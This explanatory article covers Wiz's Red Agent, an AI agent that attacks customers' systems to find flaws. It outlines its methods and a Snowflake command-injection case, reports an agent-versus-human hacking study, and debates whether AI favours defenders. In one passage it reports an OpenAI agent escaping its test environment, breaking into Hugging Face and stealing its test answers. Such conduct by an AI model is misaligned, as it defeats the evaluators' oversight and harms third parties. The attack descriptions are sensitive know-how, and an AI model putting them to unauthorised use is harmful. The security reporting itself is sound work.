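When Nagli hunted for bounties, his automation found leads and he checked them by hand. AI now does much of the checking too. He told Calcalist in July 2026 that he used to wake up hoping he had found a vulnerability overnight, but that now the AI reports that it has compromised an organisation and lists the secrets it found.

He was talking about Red Agent, which Wiz opened to customers as a public preview in April 2026 and has since made generally available. It runs on other companies' language models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus, according to Wiz's *Red Agent and Claude Opus*. Wiz's researchers build the surrounding software, which gives the models targets, tools and methods.

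### How Red Agent works

Suppose Fennel & Row becomes a Wiz customer. Wiz connects to the shop's cloud accounts and can list the servers there, including the test server that nobody remembers. A crawler adds to the list by searching the code that the shop's websites send to visitors' browsers for requests that aren't openly offered on any page. Red Agent then picks the systems most likely to be vulnerable.

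One of them is a chatbot that someone in marketing built with an AI coding tool. Red Agent sends the chatbot's server a request with a made-up access token, and the server accepts it without checking the token. The agent asks the chatbot which tables its database contains, then asks for some names and addresses. The chatbot provides them, which proves that the flaw is real. Wiz (2026) described this case, apart from the furniture, in its launch announcement.

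If a request fails, the agent uses the server's reply to decide what to try next. In another case from the announcement, a members-only community site rejected a request because it had no "tenant ID", a code for the organisation running that community. Red Agent found the code in the public login page, worked out where to put it from the site's scripts, and received the full list of members. Wiz says this took five minutes.

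Nagli and his partners had searched an FIA site's code by hand in much the same way. A signature-based scan would have missed both flaws. Red Agent is therefore starting to do the work that Nagli used to recommend to bounty hunters because automation handled it badly.

Herzberg said that Nagli attacks like an outsider, with no internal visibility. Red Agent also attacks from outside, but it chooses its targets from an insider's list. A criminal without that list would first have to find Fennel & Row's test server.

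### How many flaws does it find?

Nagli told Calcalist that Wiz scans roughly 200 environments a week (an environment is, roughly, one customer's cloud systems) and finds thousands of critical vulnerabilities in them. He said about 30% of Wiz's customers, "including 65% of the Fortune 100", trust it to do this automatically.

The Fortune 100 figure probably isn't about Red Agent. Wiz states on its homepage that more than 65% of Fortune 100 companies trust Wiz, a figure that covers all its products. For Nagli's version to be true as well, nearly every Fortune 100 customer would have to be among the 30% using automatic attacks. He or the newspaper most likely combined two separate facts.

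The weekly total of 2,000 is also hard to match with Wiz's other numbers. In *Introducing the Red Agent POV Series*, Nagli and Aminov report about 1,000 environments in one month, which roughly fits 200 a week. But they count 5,500 vulnerabilities over that month, or fewer than 1,300 a week, and that includes some rated "high" rather than critical. Wiz's general-release announcement gives just over 10,000 critical risks for the entire preview, which is about five weeks' worth at 2,000 a week.

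Different ways of counting might explain this. Nagli and Aminov count unique findings, while a weekly figure might include old flaws that customers haven't fixed. The general-release total covers only flaws that an attacker could use without logging in. Claw Times reports an earlier Wiz claim, from May, of more than 3,000 high and critical flaws a week, so Nagli may have had that number in mind and left out the word "high".

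These figures all come from Wiz, and nobody outside the company seems to have checked them. Broken access control, where a server lets people see or do things it should refuse them, made up 54% of the unique findings. The flaws Nagli found manually at the FIA and Base44 were also of this kind.

### The Snowflake flaw

Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analysing data, keeps some of its code in public on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening an "issue" with a title. A small program then passed the title to Jira, which Snowflake's staff use to track their work.

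A change that went live on 18 June 2026 placed the issue title directly inside a command in that program. A stranger could write a title that closed the quotation marks early, and the machine would run whatever came next. Another line that seemed to limit who could trigger the program let everyone through, because it checked a property that issues don't have.

Red Agent found the flaw on 23 June. Its first attempt caused an error and its second returned a Jira access token. The token gave read access to projects on engineering, security compliance and bug bounty reports. An attacker could have used the bug bounty reports to learn about flaws that Snowflake hadn't fixed yet. Snowflake fixed the program the same day, replaced the token the next day, and said it found no evidence of unauthorised access. Unlike DeepSeek, Snowflake had invited such research through a programme on HackerOne.

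Wiz (2026) writes that Red Agent did all this "without human intervention". Later in the same post, however, Wiz writes "We crafted an issue title" and calls the failed first try "our first attempt", a few paragraphs after crediting that attempt to Red Agent. Companies often say "we" about their own software, so this may be loose writing. It could also mean that a researcher wrote the attack or helped to correct it. Checking this would require the log of the agent's work, but Wiz published only screenshots and a description. At a minimum, somebody presumably decided to point the agent at Snowflake.

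Wiz had to withdraw a different claim within hours of publishing the post on 17 August. It had blamed the flaw on Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, because the change listed "Copilot Autofix" as a co-author. The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz’s claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026) explains that GitHub had combined several edits into one and kept the names of everyone who contributed to any of them. The Hacker News, a security news site, looked at the separate edits and found that Copilot had changed a different file. GitHub says a Snowflake engineer wrote the unsafe lines in August 2025.

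Wiz corrected the post that evening to say it was unclear whether the change was AI-assisted, but added that Copilot had checked the code and missed the flaw. GitHub denies this too, saying Copilot Autofix neither reviewed nor contributed to those lines. The two companies may be talking about different tools. Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak told ITPro that the scan came from GitHub Advanced Security, a code-checking product, while GitHub's denial as reported covers only Autofix.

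The Register, a technology news site that had repeated the original claim, wrote in its correction that it "won't be trusting Wiz for a very long time". ITPro names Nagli as the post's author, so the error is at least partly his. The error was also convenient for Wiz, because Google owns Wiz and Microsoft owns GitHub, and because a flaw written by one AI and caught by another is good advertising for Red Agent. The corrected post still lists the need to supervise AI-generated code among its lessons, although the case is no longer an example of that need.

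Nagli's newer title hasn't fully replaced the old one. On 18 August, Poireault (2026) still called him head of threat exposure in *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw*.

### Ten challenges

Wiz had already compared AI agents with people in a study with Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks. The two companies built ten websites, each with a flaw modelled on a real hack, and hid a string called a flag behind each flaw. An experienced human tester first solved all ten to make sure they were fair. The researchers then tested three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the same sites.

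According to Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, every model solved the same nine challenges. Six cost less than a dollar per success and the other three cost between one and ten dollars, including failed runs. In one challenge, an agent recognised the site's software from the layout of an error page and found the flag in six steps.

The agents failed at less sophisticated tasks. One challenge required searching the target's public code on GitHub for leaked passwords, but no agent looked beyond the website. In another, the flag was in an open folder called "uploads". The agents guessed folder names from lists they wrote themselves, and those whose lists lacked that word moved on to cryptographic attacks.

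The researchers also had the agents search the whole domain without telling them which site to attack. The agents found fewer flags, at 2 to 2.5 times the cost. In a real incident, an agent spent an hour and about 500 actions searching a handful of folders the researchers had given it, and found nothing. A human investigator searched again with a much longer list of names, found a login page for a messaging system, and got in with the default password after about five minutes. The comparison was a little unfair because the agent had started from the results of a weaker search.

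Nagli's part in the study is unclear. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* credits "Wiz Research and Irregular" without naming individuals. But one challenge is called "Nagli Airlines" and another recreates the DeepSeek database, so he probably supplied some of the original hacks. He also spoke for the study in the press, alongside Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo.

Drawing on that interview, Goldman (2026) reported in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* that the agents did for under $50 what would typically cost close to $100,000 in human work. The larger figure appears to be the total of the bounties paid for the original hacks, $92,300, which includes $12,000 for the challenge that every model failed. More importantly, the agents knew that each site had a flaw, while a bounty hunter has to find which of a company's thousands of pages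 has one and earns nothing for the rest. Calcalist's *Wiz and Irregular find AI can crack complex targets* put more weight on this limit and concluded that the agents did well only with human guidance.

The models have improved a great deal since then, and people had already compared less favorably with AI in other tests. Euronews (2025) reported on ARTEMIS, a Stanford agent that searched the university's own systems and beat nine out of ten human testers. It could start a helper program to investigate each lead while it kept looking for others, which would address the weakness Wiz saw in its own broad search.

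### Amateurs on both sides

Nagli thinks AI has created more things to attack, and he mostly blames people who aren't developers. He uses the term "model champions" for staff in marketing, product or data science who suddenly build a website or chatbot without understanding security. He told Goldman that they put sensitive data on the public internet and are then "super easy to exploit".

The claim is plausible, and Moltbook is an extreme case, but Nagli's only evidence is his own experience. Wiz could test it with its Red Agent data by comparing applications from engineering departments with those from everyone else. The Snowflake flaw came from a professional engineer at a large software company.

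His view that attackers now need less skill has better support. In July he said that six months earlier an attacker had needed significant expertise, whereas now anyone could ask a model to hack a website and it would start looking for weaknesses. An earlier study by RAND, an American research institute, had found that AI help made no statistically significant difference to people attempting hacking tasks. But in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) compared people with the agents available in April 2026 and concluded that the agents made such attacks much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

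Nagli complained to Calcalist about "AI slop" from amateurs who ask a model for 100 vulnerabilities and submit them all in the hope of a reward. The model makes up many of them, and companies spend days sorting through the reports. Wiz's launch announcement quotes a bounty manager who had seen only "very mediocre reports from AI tools" before receiving one from Red Agent. Neither Nagli nor Wiz says what share of reports is false.

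Better models won't necessarily reduce the work of the people who review the reports. In Stanford's test, 82% of ARTEMIS's submissions were valid, so almost one in five still wasted somebody's time. Valid reports have to be checked too. According to a podcast summary on Poddtoppen, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to search code for flaws, was slowed by the need for people to validate them.

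Nagli says that models still hallucinate and that "you still need deep expertise". In the same interview, he says that a company can now build an agent more capable than the world's best researchers. Both could be true if the agent usually does excellent work but occasionally reports something false, though such errors would make it harder to trust. He expects the best bounty hunters to adapt or to join companies like Wiz.

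### Do defenders have the advantage?

Nagli believes AI may give defenders the advantage over attackers, because an attacker must first discover what a company has exposed, while the company already has that information and can give it to its own agent. The traditional view in security is that attackers have it easier, since they need only one weakness and defenders have to cover them all. Nagli also relayed Luttwak's prediction that there may eventually be no vulnerabilities at all.

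Calcalist raised a counterexample with him. That month, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. PentesterLab (2026) describes the attack as roughly 17,600 actions by an agent that stole the answers to its test because that was easier than solving it.

Nagli agreed that AI can already attack systems independently and said the models now in training would be the next leap. But he argued that defenders had a built-in advantage for the first time, and that in this case an open-source AI model had helped to find and fix the vulnerability. That example only weakly supports his argument, because the agent had already got in.

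In the study with Irregular, not knowing where to look at least doubled the cost of a success, but the cost was still under ten dollars, which wouldn't discourage many criminals. The advantage of knowing where to look should be larger at a real company, where the systems are scattered and some, like Fennel & Row's test server, are hard to find from outside.

Finding a flaw first is useful only if the company fixes it. Nagli says companies need to identify and respond to vulnerabilities within an hour. Snowflake was fixing its own code and responded quickly by normal standards, but it still took until the next day to replace the stolen token. Many companies can't fix the software they depend on, because they bought it from somebody else. Bruce Schneier, an American security expert, told Google Cloud that vendors won't like it if customers modify their products every other day because an AI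 told them to. He also said it is often cheaper to be vulnerable than to be secure.

Schneier expects defence to become automated eventually, but Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) warns that in the meantime AI gives average criminals an outsized advantage by cutting the skill, cost and time an attack requires. Sergej Epp is security chief at Sysdig, a cloud security firm that, like Wiz, sells protection against such attacks. He said in Techzine's *AI gives attackers superpowers, so defenders must use it too* that attackers now exploit a newly disclosed flaw within hours, compared with a year and a half in 2020.

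Three months after Nagli's interview, two of his colleagues published a list that does not fit well with his optimism. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine companies serving AI developers that disclosed security incidents in October, and three more in early November. Three of the nine reported signs of an attack by a swarm of AI agents. One, Zeabur, is closing because of its breach.

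The list reveals a gap in Nagli's argument. The attackers were after keys that customers had stored with these platforms, especially keys to AI models. If Fennel & Row had stored a key there, knowing its own servers perfectly wouldn't have helped, because the thief would have taken the key from the platform's servers. The list can't show who is winning overall, since nobody publishes a list of failed attacks.

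Read and McCarthy followed two stolen keys and found that the thieves tested both within 30 minutes of the reported theft. Nagli's one-hour standard would have been too slow to prevent that first use, but it would still have prevented most of the damage. On one key, heavy use began only four days later, when the thief made about 800,000 requests to AI models in thirty hours. The owner could have prevented this by replacing the key in time, but first had to learn that another company had lost it.

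Wiz benefits from both halves of Nagli's message. Fear of AI attackers gives customers a reason to buy an AI defender, and they are more likely to do so if they believe defenders can win. Red Agent's totals count the flaws it finds, so they don't show whether defenders are winning. It would be more useful to know how many of those flaws customers fix before an attacker uses them.
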